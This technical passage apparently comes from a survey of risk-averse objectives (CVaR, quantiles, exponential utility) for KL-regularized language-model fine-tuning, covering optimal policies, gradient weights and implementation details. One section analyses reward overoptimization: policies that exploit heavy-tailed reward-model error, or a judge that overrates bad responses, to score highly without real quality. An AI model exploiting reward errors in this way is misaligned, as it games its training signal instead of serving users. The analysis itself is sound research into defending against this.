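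Noorani and colleagues also describe maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which amounts to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, as a special case of their risk-seeking objective. To obtain it, they assume that the baseline distribution is uniform, which they call a heuristic assumption. But once the baseline is fixed, the exponential utility contains no policy to optimize. The two objectives share a value, but this does not make maximum-entropy reinforcement learning risk-seeking.

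*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) uses separate weights for the KL penalty on the policy and a KL penalty on the environment's random transitions. The sign of the transition weight determines whether the controller is optimistic or pessimistic about events outside its control. The coefficient β in language-model training corresponds only to the policy weight.

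### KL inside the functional

The KL-penalized reward is r_KL(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). When the KL penalty is inside the risk functional F, the trainer maximizes F(r_KL) for each prompt. Liu and colleagues use this objective for their CVaR training.

Suppose F never exceeds the mean and returns constants unchanged. Then for any policy,

F(r_KL) ≤ E[r_KL] = E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ β log Z.

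The ordinary optimum π* satisfies log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z, so its KL-penalized reward is β log Z for every response. Since F returns constants unchanged, π* reaches the upper bound. The last inequality is strict for every other policy, so π* is the only optimum.

CVaR at any α, exponential utility with negative λ, and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation all meet the two conditions. If the policy can take any distribution over responses and training converges, choosing among them has no effect. In the example, π* produces the harmful reply about 45 times less often than the reference policy. The KL term therefore adds 3.80 to that reply's reward of −3, giving 0.80, the same total as for every other response, so there is no lower tail to penalize.

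CVaR with the KL penalty inside also has no local optimum other than π*. For a fixed threshold η, the objective is concave in the policy, so moving any other policy slightly toward π* raises its CVaR.

The quantile fails the first condition because it can exceed the mean. At α = 0.25, the quantile doesn't depend on how bad the worst outcomes are if they happen less than 25% of the time. The policy that maximizes it gives the harmful reply just under 25% of the probability and divides the rest so that the other three replies have equal KL-penalized rewards. The 0.25-quantile is then 1.09, compared with 0.80 under π*. A trainer who chose the quantile to limit bad outcomes would more than double the rate of the harmful reply, from 10% to almost 25%.

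Exponential utility with positive λ also exceeds the mean, yet π* remains optimal up to a limit. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, prove that for a deterministic system the risk-neutral regularized optimum also solves the risk-sensitive problem. Text generation is deterministic in their sense, because the next state is just the current text plus the chosen token. Their condition on the risk parameter becomes λ < 1/β here. To see why, substitute r_KL = β log Z − β log(π/π*), which turns the objective into

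β log Z + (1/λ) log Σ π(y)^(1−λβ) π*(y)^(λβ).

The second term is −β times a Rényi divergence between π and π*, which is related to the KL divergence and is never negative when λβ < 1. At λ = 1/β, the second term is zero for every policy that gives each response some probability. Every such policy, including the untrained reference policy, then scores 0.80, as the duality implies, so training cannot raise the score. Above 1/β, π* becomes the worst policy, and the score grows without limit as the probability of some response approaches zero.

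### Why trained policies still differ

In practice, α does affect the trained policies. Liu and colleagues compared 70-million-parameter models trained at different levels of α by an earlier CVaR method. On a safety task, where higher scores mean less harmful responses, the model trained at α = 0.1 had a CVaR at level 0.2 of 8.48, and the model trained at α = 0.9 had 5.57. The standard deviations over five seeds were about 0.2. The two models were closer when CVaR was measured at level 0.8, with scores of 9.14 and 8.74. If both had reached π*, their scores would have been equal at each level.

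Liu and colleagues also train a single model that takes α as an input, and they analyze the frontier of the best attainable CVaR at each α. For unrestricted policies, the best attainable CVaR at every α is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts, so the frontier is flat. The control users get by changing α must therefore come from something the proof does not cover.

Limited capacity could make the tail matter again, because it can prevent the policy from equalizing the KL-penalized rewards. Suppose the network cannot distinguish the harmful reply from the excellent one and has to give them equal probability. Ordinary training at β = 1 gives each of them 3.8%. Maximizing CVaR at α = 0.25 with the penalty inside gives each of them 0.3%, so nearly all the excellent replies are lost too.

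Early stopping has a similar effect. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so the KL bonus is zero and the KL-penalized reward equals r. CVaR therefore initially emphasizes the harmful and useless replies, while the mean gives every reply its ordinary weight. As a result, the two runs take different paths to the same optimum. With the small values of β in common use, that optimum is far from the reference policy, and most runs stop well before reaching it.

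The proof also assumes that each response has a fixed reward. If the excellent reply earns 0 or 4 at random, no policy can make r_KL constant. For exponential utility, the trainer can still find the optimal policy by replacing each reward with its certainty equivalent and then using the ordinary formula. At λ = −1, the coin flip has a certainty equivalent of 0.67, and the optimal policy gives the excellent reply 12% of the time, down from 33%. Applying the functional to raters before training results in the same policy. Random user replies and tool outputs within a conversation break the equivalence in the same way.

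When the tail is pooled across prompts, π* still maximizes the CVaR of the KL-penalized reward, but other policies can tie with it. Under π* this reward is constant within each prompt but differs between prompts, because Z(x) differs. Suppose half of the prompts are the running example and the other half are easier versions on which every reward is 4 points higher. At α = 0.5 the tail contains only the harder prompts, so a policy that matches π* on those and the reference policy on the easier ones scores as well as π*. A network with limited capacity would then use it on the harder prompts. Pooling can be worse for the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which may reward the policy for doing badly on easy prompts because that reduces the spread.

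### KL outside the functional

With the penalty outside, the trainer maximizes F(r) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). For CVaR this means maximizing

η − E_π[(η − r)₊]/α − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over both the policy and η, where (η − r)₊ is the shortfall below η, or zero if there is none. For a fixed η, this is ordinary KL-regularized training with the modified reward η − (η − r)₊/α. The closed form therefore applies:

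π_η(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(−(η − r(y))₊/(αβ)),

and its value is V(η) = η + β log E_ref[exp(−(η − r)₊/(αβ))]. It remains to choose the η that maximizes V. The slope of V is 1 − π_η(r < η)/α, so V peaks where η is an α-quantile of the policy that η itself produces.

Under this formula, reward differences between responses that score below η affect the policy as if the KL coefficient were αβ, which is 0.25 in the example. Reward differences above η have no effect, so those responses keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy.

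Exponential utility has no closed form of this kind, because the policy appears on both sides of the solution. Let M = E_π[exp(λr)]. Moving a little probability to response y changes the utility at the rate exp(λr(y))/(λM), up to a constant that is the same for all responses. At an optimum this rate must balance the change in the KL penalty, which gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( exp(λr(y))/(λβM) ).

M and the policy depend on each other, so the trainer has to find a value of M that matches the policy computed from it. With λ = −1 and β = 1, one can start from the reference policy's M of 2.57, compute the policy, recompute M and repeat until M settles at 0.372.

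*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives a general optimality condition for an objective minus a KL penalty and applies it to objectives that depend on several samples. Its argument also explains why the optimal policy gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. Raising a response's probability from zero to a small value changes the reward term in proportion to the increase, but lowers the KL penalty by a larger amount.

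The table compares the solutions at β = 1, with CVaR at α = 0.25.

| Policy | Harmful | Useless | Decent | Excellent | Mean | CVaR | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0 |
| Mean, or CVaR with KL inside | 0.2% | 17.9% | 48.7% | 33.1% | 1.14 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| CVaR with KL outside | <0.001% | 1.4% | 78.8% | 19.7% | 1.18 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Exponential, λ = −1, KL outside | <0.001% | 11.1% | 60.6% | 28.3% | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
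| Exponential, λ = 1, KL outside | 4.7% | 24.0% | 38.1% | 33.2% | 0.91 | −0.56 | 0.22 |

With CVaR outside, the harmful reply appears about once in 45 million samples, compared with once in 450 for the risk-neutral policy. The excellent reply also becomes less common, because CVaR does not make it any more likely relative to the decent reply than it was under the reference policy.

The risk-averse policies have higher means than the policy trained on the mean because they moved further from the reference policy. Comparing two objectives at the same β therefore hides the trade-off between mean reward and CVaR. Lowering β to about 0.68 in ordinary training produces the same KL divergence as the CVaR policy (0.62), with a mean reward of 1.37 and a CVaR of 0.60. At this KL divergence, CVaR training lowers the mean by 0.19 and raises the CVaR by 0.34.

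### Several local optima

CVaR and exponential utility with negative λ are convex in the policy, which can make them hard to maximize. CVaR is convex because it is the maximum over η of expressions that are linear in the policy. For example, a policy that always earns 0 has a CVaR of 0 and one that always earns 2 has a CVaR of 2, but using each half the time gives a CVaR at α = 0.25 of 0, below the average of 1. Moving partway toward a better policy can therefore leave CVaR unchanged. The negative KL penalty is concave, and adding it to a convex objective can produce several local maxima.

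In the example, V(η) = η + log E_ref[exp(−4(η − r)₊)] has three.

| η | Value | Useless | Decent | Excellent | CVaR | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.4% | 78.8% | 19.7% | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −0.23 | 0.1% | 6.8% | 93.1% | 1.72 | 1.95 |

Each peak corresponds to a local optimum in the space of policies, because a small change in the policy leaves its 0.25-quantile unchanged. At η = 0, the policy almost never gives the harmful reply, and the worst quarter of outcomes consists of useless replies. Converting a few of these into decent ones raises the KL penalty without improving the worst quarter, which remains entirely useless replies until their share of all replies falls below 25%.

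Training by small, exact gradient steps from the reference policy ends at this inferior peak because the policy's 0.25-quantile starts at 0 and stays there throughout. The result scores −0.11 on the CVaR objective, slightly worse than the −0.09 from ordinary training, which does not target the tail. Starting CVaR training from the ordinarily trained policy instead leads to the best peak, because harmful and useless replies together make up only 18% of that policy's output and its quantile is already 1. Another remedy is to evaluate V(η) at several thresholds before training, which is possible because V depends only on rewards under the reference policy. Noisy gradients might also move a real run from one peak to another, but not reliably.

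Strengthening the KL penalty to β = 5 removes the problem, leaving only the peak at η = 0. In the example, exponential utility has one optimum at λ = −1 but three at λ = −5, with values of 0.09, 0.36 and −0.30.

With positive λ, exponential utility is the logarithm of a linear function of the policy, divided by a positive number, so it is concave. It stays concave after the KL penalty is subtracted, and the optimum is unique. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) note this for risk-seeking exponential utility and prove that the average reward of the best of N samples is also concave. Their algorithm replaces each response's reward with the rate at which the objective would change if that response became more likely, then runs a standard GRPO update with the KL penalty as a separate term. They show that exact updates converge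 to the optimum exponentially fast when the objective is concave and sufficiently smooth.

Takakura and colleagues list CVaR among the objectives their algorithm covers. The algorithm can run on CVaR, but its convergence guarantee requires concavity, so the guarantee doesn't rule out the inferior peaks in the example. Risk-seeking objectives are easier to optimize in this respect, but in the table the policy for λ = 1 still has a 4.7% chance of giving the harmful reply.

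### Where the penalty sits in the code

PPO usually includes the KL penalty in the reward, so CVaR computed on the total return also covers the penalty. Chaudhary and colleagues set up their CVaR training this way. The original GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead, so a risk functional of the group's rewards excludes it. The two setups can therefore train toward different policies even with the same α, β and reward model.

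Whether the KL penalty is inside or outside the risk functional depends on whether the trainer applies the functional before or after subtracting the log-ratio, not on where the penalty appears in the code. For example, a PPO trainer with the penalty in the reward can still train the outside objective if it first replaces r with η − (η − r)₊/α and then subtracts the log-ratio.

The location of the KL penalty affects whether the gradients are correct. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares two KL estimators, the plain log-ratio log(π/π_ref) and GRPO's nonnegative estimator, in each of the two positions.

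| Estimator | Position | Gradient when sampling from the current policy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | reward | unbiased | stable |
| Log-ratio | loss | biased | unstable |
| GRPO's estimator | reward | biased | collapses |
| GRPO's estimator | loss | biased | stable |

Both estimators are correct on average, but differentiating an estimate at sampled tokens ignores how the policy affects which tokens are sampled. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that the plain log-ratio in the loss has an expected gradient of zero on fresh samples, so it does not restrain the policy on average.

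The gradient of GRPO's estimator, π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1, is (1 − π_ref/π) times the gradient of log π. Averaged over samples from π, this is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of the intended KL(π ‖ π_ref). If each response in the example counts as one token, and the trainer maximizes mean reward without GRPO's normalization, the optimum at β = 1 is proportional to π_ref/(2.21 − r). It gives the harmful reply 1.9% of the time, about nine times as often as the intended optimum. The swapped divergence heavily penalizes a policy for nearly eliminating any response that the reference policy produces, including the responses that risk-averse training is most meant to remove. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, repeats a recommendation to use half the squared log-ratio instead, because differentiating it in the loss gives the correct gradient on fresh samples.

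*ARES* (2025) argues for keeping the penalty in GRPO's loss on other grounds, claiming that merging it into the return adds a signal unrelated to the task and inflates the variance of the advantages. This is plausible when the log-ratio is mostly noise. Near the optimum, however, the log-ratio tracks the reward, and at π* the merged return is constant. In the example, the variance at π* is 0 if the penalty is merged and 0.53 if it isn't. A team that moves the penalty to reduce variance should check whether it has also changed its risk objective.

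### Heavy-tailed reward error

The discussion so far has assumed a correct reward, but a learned reward contains errors, and the KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage they do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty can limit this damage depends on the tail of the error distribution. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls at least exponentially with their size, optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true utility as the KL penalty is relaxed. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward with no more true utility than the base model.

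For example, suppose that under the reference policy the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, and that the highest rewards are all errors. A policy moves 0.1% of its probability to responses that score above one million and otherwise stays the same. Its mean reward rises by at least about a thousand, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.034. The true quality of its responses hardly changes. Moving a smaller probability further into the tail can raise the mean reward more with less KL divergence.

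The average in the duality, E_ref[exp(r/β)], is infinite for such a reward at every β. Dymetman requires this average to be finite for the optimal policy to exist. If true quality and error are instead independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1, exponential reweighting raises the mean of each by 1/β. At β = 0.1, the policy therefore gains 10 points of true quality and 10 points of error.

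CVaR over responses offers limited protection. It makes the low-KL version of the exploit useless, because 0.1% of responses can't raise the average of the worst quarter. But a policy can move all its probability to responses that score above a million. Its CVaR is then at least a million and its KL divergence is 41, so the exploit still raises the objective at any ordinary β, whether the KL penalty is inside or outside the CVaR. Fixing η helps, because the modified reward η − (η − r)₊/α then never exceeds η, however high the score r is. This protection disappears if the trainer chooses η to maximize the objective.

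The same thing happens with bounded scores in the setting of Dandapanthula and colleagues, where the judge overrates a rare kind of bad response. At β = 0.1 and α = 0.25, the best policy for CVaR with the KL penalty outside the CVaR gives bad responses essentially 100% of the time, compared with 99.6% under ordinary training. The reference policy is also a local optimum, at η = 0, so a run that starts there might stay safe by accident. Risk aversion over responses treats every score as correct, so it guards against responses that score low but not against bad responses that the judge overrates.

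The risk from heavy-tailed error depends on the reward model. Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete optimization method to search for high-scoring text and found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future reward sources may not be, since heavy tails are common in many real-world applications. Real models also generate responses of limited length, so the set of possible responses is finite and the average reward cannot be infinite. The practical danger is that a small β allows the policy to find a few responses with extreme scores.

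A trainer can also change the penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that KL-regularized methods, including DPO, remain prone to overoptimization, and proposes chi-squared regularization. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy, so it grows much faster than KL when the policy makes a rare response common. In the example with tail 1/t³, moving 0.1% of the probability above one million gives a chi-squared divergence of about 10¹². If the penalty is β times this divergence, the gain in mean reward minus the penalty is at most the variance of the reward under the reference policy divided by 4β, which is 0.19 here at β = 1. The same limit applies to genuine improvements, so a trainer who switches penalties has to choose β again.

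## Gradient weights for CVaR, quantile and exponential-utility objectives

The optimal policies in the previous section came from sums over all four possible responses. A real trainer has only a sample of responses and must estimate from it how to change the policy. For the mean reward, the standard estimate multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward and averages the products:

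∇E[r] = E[r ∇log π(y)].

A risk objective replaces r with a different weight and leaves the rest of the gradient step unchanged. Adding the same constant to every weight doesn't change the expected gradient, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses. Only differences between weights matter, so a response with a weight of zero becomes more likely when the other weights are negative. The derivations below treat each response's reward as fixed and keep the KL penalty as a separate term.

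### Deriving the weights

The α-quantile η is the reward level at which P(r ≤ η) = α. If a change in the policy raises P(r ≤ η) slightly at the old η, the quantile falls by that increase divided by f(η), the density of rewards at η. *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Hu and Peng, 2022) turns this relation into a policy gradient. Every response with a reward at or below η gets the weight −1/f(η), no matter how far below η the reward is, and all other responses get 0.

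CVaR is the average of the quantiles at all levels below α, so its gradient weight is the average of their weights. A response with reward r has a negative weight for every quantile between r and η. Averaging over levels cancels the density and leaves only the distance from r to η, so the weight is −(η − r)₊/α and requires no density estimate.

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) derives the same weight by differentiating the tail average directly, assuming continuous rewards. A change in the policy alters the probabilities inside the tail and moves the edge of the tail. Subtracting η from each reward accounts for the moving edge.

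Ordinary training allows any constant to be subtracted from the reward, but here the constant has to be η, because ∇log π does not average to zero over the tail alone. Tamar and colleagues illustrate the error of leaving out the subtraction with a normally distributed payoff of mean θ and variance 1, at α = 0.5. The correct gradient with respect to θ is 1. Without the subtraction, their formula gives about 1 − 0.80θ (their appendix prints a plus sign by mistake), which has the wrong sign when θ is above 1.25. The same failure can occur when a trainer keeps only the worst quarter of responses and multiplies each one's ∇log π by its raw reward. If all the rewards are positive, every term pushes to make a bad response more likely.

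*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient for range value-at-risk, the average reward between two quantiles η_1 and η_2 at levels α_1 and α_2. The gradient weight grows as the reward falls below η_2 but stops growing at η_1, so a reward below η_1 counts no more than one at η_1. Range value-at-risk equals CVaR when α_1 = 0 and approaches the quantile as α_1 approaches α_2.

For exponential utility, the chain rule gives exp(λr)/(λE[exp(λr)]). Subtracting the constant 1/λ makes the weights average to zero.

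| Objective | Weight on ∇log π(y) |
|---|---|
| Mean | r − E[r] |
| Quantile | −1/f(η) if r ≤ η, otherwise 0 |
| CVaR | −(η − r)₊/α |
| Range value-at-risk | −(η_2 − max(r, η_1))₊/(α_2 − α_1) |
| Exponential utility | (exp(λr)/E[exp(λr)] − 1)/λ |

For small λ, the exponential-utility weight is approximately d + (λ/2)(d² − var(r)), where d is the reward minus its mean. The second term is a small correction to the ordinary advantage, d.

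### The weights for a batch of eight

Suppose eight responses to one prompt earn the rewards in the first column below, with a mean of 0.5. The 0.25-quantile is the second-lowest reward, −0.8, the 0.5-quantile is 0.5 and the 0.75-quantile is 1.3. Jiang and colleagues' smoothing formula gives an estimated density of 0.136 at −0.8. The range column covers levels 0.25 to 0.75.

| Reward | Mean | Quantile, α = 0.25 | CVaR, α = 0.25 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | Range | Exponential, λ = −1 | Exponential, λ = 1 |
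|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | −2.9 | −7.4 | −6.4 | −5.8 | −4.2 | −4.62 | −0.97 |
| −0.8 | −1.3 | −7.4 | 0 | −2.6 | −4.2 | −0.14 | −0.88 |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −2.4 | 0.54 | −0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 | 0.69 | −0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.79 | −0.32 |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 2.6 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 2.72 |

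CVaR at α = 0.25 should average over the worst two responses, but only the worst has a nonzero weight, because the second-worst sets the threshold and so is at zero distance from it. Subtracting the average weight of −0.8 gives −5.6 for the worst response and +0.8 for each of the other seven. The update therefore reinforces the response scoring 0.1 as strongly as the one scoring 2.6. Exponential utility at λ = −1 nearly does the same, since its weights for the best six responses range only from 0.54 to 0.96.

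### A threshold optimized together with the policy

CVaR and exponential utility belong to a family called optimized certainty equivalents. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, define its members as

max over η of η + E[u(r − η)],

where u is a utility function. Choosing u(t) = min(t/α, 0) gives CVaR. For negative λ, u(t) = (exp(λt) − 1)/λ gives exponential utility, and the best η is then the certainty equivalent itself, −0.67 for the batch above.

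As with CVaR in the previous section, training is ordinary when η is fixed, here with the transformed reward η + u(r − η). The trainer can alternate between updating the policy on that reward and updating η. At the best η, a small change in η has no first-order effect on the objective, so the policy gradient doesn't need a term for how η shifts as the policy changes. The weight is u(r − η), which reproduces the CVaR and exponential rows of the first table.

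Setting u(t) = t − ct² makes the objective the mean reward minus c times the variance, with η equal to the mean. The best response in the batch has a reward 2.1 above the mean, so at c = 1 its weight is 2.1 − 2.1² = −2.31. This is below the average weight of −2.15, so the update makes that response slightly less likely.

With positive λ, the maximum over η becomes a minimum. Training then has to maximize the objective over the policy while minimizing it over η, which can make joint gradient steps less stable. Computing the exponential weights directly from a batch avoids this. The quantile is not in the family, which is why its gradient requires a density.

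When a task gives rewards over several steps, the best next action can depend on how much reward the policy has already collected. Wang and colleagues therefore add to the state a budget that starts at η and falls by each reward received. They prove that, with the right starting budget, the best risk-neutral policy in this enlarged problem also maximizes the optimized certainty equivalent in the original one. When a language model receives a single reward at the end of its response, the budget stays at η until then and adds no information.

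### Three ways to find the threshold

Tamar and colleagues sort the n rewards in a batch and take the one at position ⌈αn⌉ as η. They tested this on Tetris, with α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, starting from a policy partly trained on mean reward. The resulting policy had a lower average score than one trained on mean reward throughout, but a higher CVaR. It also avoided building deep one-column gaps, which score well when a piece fills them but raise the stack dangerously.

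Jiang and colleagues instead keep a running estimate and update it after each response:

η ← η + a(α − 1{r ≤ η}),

where a is a step size and 1{r ≤ η} is 1 if the reward is at or below η. With α = 0.25 and a = 0.1, a reward above η raises it by 0.025 and a reward at or below η lowers it by 0.075. These changes balance when one reward in four falls at or below η. The policy's step size must shrink faster than the threshold's, so that the threshold can keep up with the changing policy. Jiang and Hu (2023), in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms*, present a later version of the method, including a variant that takes several policy updates per simulated episode.

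A running estimate of the threshold uses many batches, which helps when each batch is small. But a single estimate is computed from all prompts' rewards, so it defines the tail of the pooled distribution. Training on the tail within each prompt requires a separate threshold for each prompt.

The density f(η) multiplies every quantile weight equally, so Jiang and colleagues first drop it from the update, then add back an estimate of it to speed up training. Dropping the density matters more when the objective has a separate KL penalty. In the batch above, dropping it makes the quantile term 7.4 times smaller, which has the same effect on the optimum as making β 7.4 times larger.

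Liu and colleagues train a second network to predict η from the prompt and α, which gives each prompt its own threshold. Its update has the same balance as the running estimate, with the step scaled by 1/α. They show that the error of the gradient estimates falls on the order of 1/(Bn) + 1/B for B prompts with n responses each, so extra responses per prompt eventually stop helping. In most of their comparisons at a fixed α, this method achieved a higher CVaR than selecting the lowest-scoring responses in each batch. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of learning the threshold, because the selection method also pooled responses across prompts.

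An inaccurate threshold η does limited harm to a CVaR objective. CVaR is the objective's maximum over η, so an η that doesn't attain the maximum gives a lower bound on CVaR, and an exact policy step raises that bound. With a quantile objective, however, the wrong η trains a different quantile.

### An extra term when the KL penalty is inside

If CVaR applies to the KL-penalized reward, which depends on the policy, differentiating that reward adds −β/α to the weight of every response at or below η. Omitting this term changes the expected gradient because it applies only to the tail, whereas the corresponding term in ordinary training is the same for all responses and has no effect on average. Liu and colleagues include the CVaR term.

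In the four-response example, training starts from the reference policy with β = 1 and α = 0.25. The CVaR weight alone lowers the probability of the harmful reply until that reply's KL-penalized reward rises to match that of the useless reply, which still has more than 40% of the probability. All the weights −(η − r_KL)₊/α are then zero and training stops. The extra term still gives the harmful and useless replies a weight of −4, so the full gradient keeps shifting probability toward the better replies. The previous section's result that this objective has no inferior local optimum therefore helps only a trainer who uses the full gradient. An implementation that subtracts the log-ratio and then treats the result as a fixed reward omits the extra term.

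### How many responses the tail needs

With eight responses and α = 0.1, the tail should contain 0.8 of a response, so the sorted estimate sets the threshold at the lowest reward in the batch. Every weight is then zero and the policy receives no gradient, whatever the rewards are. At this α, the sorted estimate can produce a nonzero weight only with at least 11 responses. Another threshold rule can restore the gradient, but 43% of batches of eight would still contain no response from the true worst tenth.

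Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias of the sorted estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. In their example of a normal payoff with mean θ, the estimate averages exactly (⌈αn⌉ − 1)/(αn) times the true gradient, because the response at the threshold always has zero weight. At α = 0.25, this is 50% for 8 responses and 94% for 64. When αn is a whole number, the next higher reward is an equally valid threshold, and using it removes the bias in this example. In the batch of eight, this threshold would move η from −0.8 to 0.1 and give the two worst responses weights of −10 and −3.6.

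The variance is harder to reduce. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) describes CVaR gradients as losing a factor of 1/α in sample efficiency, because the update uses only a fraction α of the batch. The normal example gives similar factors. Even if the trainer knows η exactly, the CVaR gradient estimate has 4.7 times the variance of the mean-reward gradient estimate when α = 0.25, and 11.5 times when α = 0.1. Matching the precision of eight responses under the mean objective would take about 38 and 92 responses respectively.

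Exponential utility uses every response, but their influence can be very uneven. At λ = −1, the worst response in the batch contributes 70% of the sum of exp(λr), and the effective sample size (the squared sum of these terms divided by the sum of their squares) is 1.9 out of 8. At λ = −5, the worst response contributes more than 99.9% of the sum. Its gradient weight is then about −1.4, and each of the other seven gets about 0.2, regardless of its reward.

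The batch also limits how strongly the estimate can respond to a rare failure. In a batch of n responses, one response's exp(λr) can be at most n times the average, so its weight can't go below −(n − 1)/|λ|, which is −7 for eight responses at λ = −1. If a failure occurs once in a thousand responses and is bad enough to dominate the true average, its correct weight at the same λ is close to −999. Most batches miss this failure, and the ones that include it give it far too little weight. A large |λ| also shrinks the whole update, since every weight includes a factor of 1/λ. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* proves this slowdown for positive λ, where raising λ beyond some value reduces the gain in the best action's probability from one step.

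One remedy is importance sampling, which draws bad outcomes more often than the policy produces them and corrects for this by dividing each outcome's contribution by how much it was oversampled. Tamar and colleagues found that it more than doubled convergence speed in Tetris at α = 0.01 with 200 games per update. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) develops a related method that learns the sampling distribution during optimization. The learned distribution converges to one concentrated on the tail.

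This is difficult to apply to language models. Tamar and colleagues changed the random events in the game, but for a single prompt the only randomness is in the policy's sampling. The trainer would have to sample from a different policy and weight each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, which can vary enormously for long responses. Greenberg and colleagues oversample difficult environment conditions, and the closest equivalent is to oversample difficult prompts. This helps with a tail across prompts but doesn't produce more bad responses to a given prompt.

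### Flat regions

A CVaR gradient can also be zero because the objective is flat, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success". If more than a fraction α of responses share the lowest reward, they fill the whole tail. Their rewards equal the threshold and every better response lies above it, so all the weights are zero.

One example is a maze with a short route, where a guard sometimes demands a large payment, and a longer safe route, which has the better CVaR at α = 0.05. Early in training, as many as 90% of attempts reached neither the goal nor the guard and earned the same low score. The few successes fell outside the tail, and standard CVaR training never learned the safe route.

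A batch can produce a nonzero gradient by chance if it contains unusually few of the worst outcomes. Greenberg and colleagues bound the probability of this. With α = 0.05, batches of 400 and 25% of attempts sharing the lowest score, the probability of it happening even once in a million updates is below one in ten million. It happens more often with small batches because their quantile estimates are noisier.

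Their remedy is to start training at α = 1, where CVaR equals the ordinary mean, and gradually lower α to its target. Combined with oversampling of difficult conditions, this gave higher CVaR and higher mean returns than standard CVaR training in the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task. In the four-response example, lowering α gradually would work much like starting CVaR training from the ordinarily trained policy, which leads to the best local optimum.

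### Rewards of 0 and 1

Flat regions are unavoidable with a verifiable reward. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, then

CVaR = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α).

When p is below 1 − α, wrong answers fill the entire tail, so CVaR and its gradient are both 0. When p is above 1 − α, the gradient is 1/α times the ordinary gradient of p. At α = 0.25, CVaR training therefore gets no gradient from prompts that the policy answers correctly less than 75% of the time, and four times the ordinary gradient from the rest. Lowering α excludes more prompts.

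The quantile is worse because its gradient with respect to p is zero everywhere except at p = 1 − α, where the quantile jumps from 0 to 1 and the gradient does not exist.

The table gives the factor by which each objective multiplies the ordinary gradient of p. The objective in the last row is the average reward of the best quarter of responses (the range value-at-risk from level 0.75 to 1).

| Objective | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
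|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Exponential utility, λ = −2 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 1.95 |
| Exponential utility, λ = 2 | 1.95 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Range value-at-risk, 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the best quarter | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When a risk-sensitive objective is applied to the rewards within each prompt, risk aversion shifts gradient weight toward prompts the policy already answers well, and risk seeking shifts it toward hard ones. Exponential utility never sets a prompt's weight to zero, so it is the safer choice for verifiable rewards.

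With a finite sample, the sorted CVaR estimate optimizes a different objective from exact CVaR. For eight responses at α = 0.25, it maximizes the probability that all eight answers are correct. The estimate has a nonzero weight only when exactly one answer is wrong, and its expected gradient is 4p⁷ times the gradient of p, which is the gradient of p⁸/2. The factor 4p⁷ is 1.9 at p = 0.9 and 0.03 at p = 0.5, where exact CVaR would give 4 and 0.

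Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to discrete rewards so that their theory applies, and they report no problems with the discrete scores in Tetris. With 0/1 rewards, noise does not solve the problem, because the tail on a hard prompt still consists entirely of wrong answers and the remaining gradient is only as large as the noise.

Pooling single responses across prompts does not help either. The formula then applies to the average success rate, so CVaR training either has zero gradient or is identical to ordinary training with a step size 1/α times as large. Ren and colleagues argue that risk-averse objectives strengthen the signal from hard problems. For 0/1 rewards, CVaR does the opposite within a single prompt. Their method sums the scores of several questions before applying the risk measure, so the reward can take more than two values.

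## Risk-averse training with PPO

PPO needs little modification to train on a lower tail. Chaudhary and colleagues' method, risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), discards the better-scoring part of each batch and runs ordinary PPO on the rest. They use RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) to mean ordinary PPO training against a reward model.

### Training on the lowest-scoring responses

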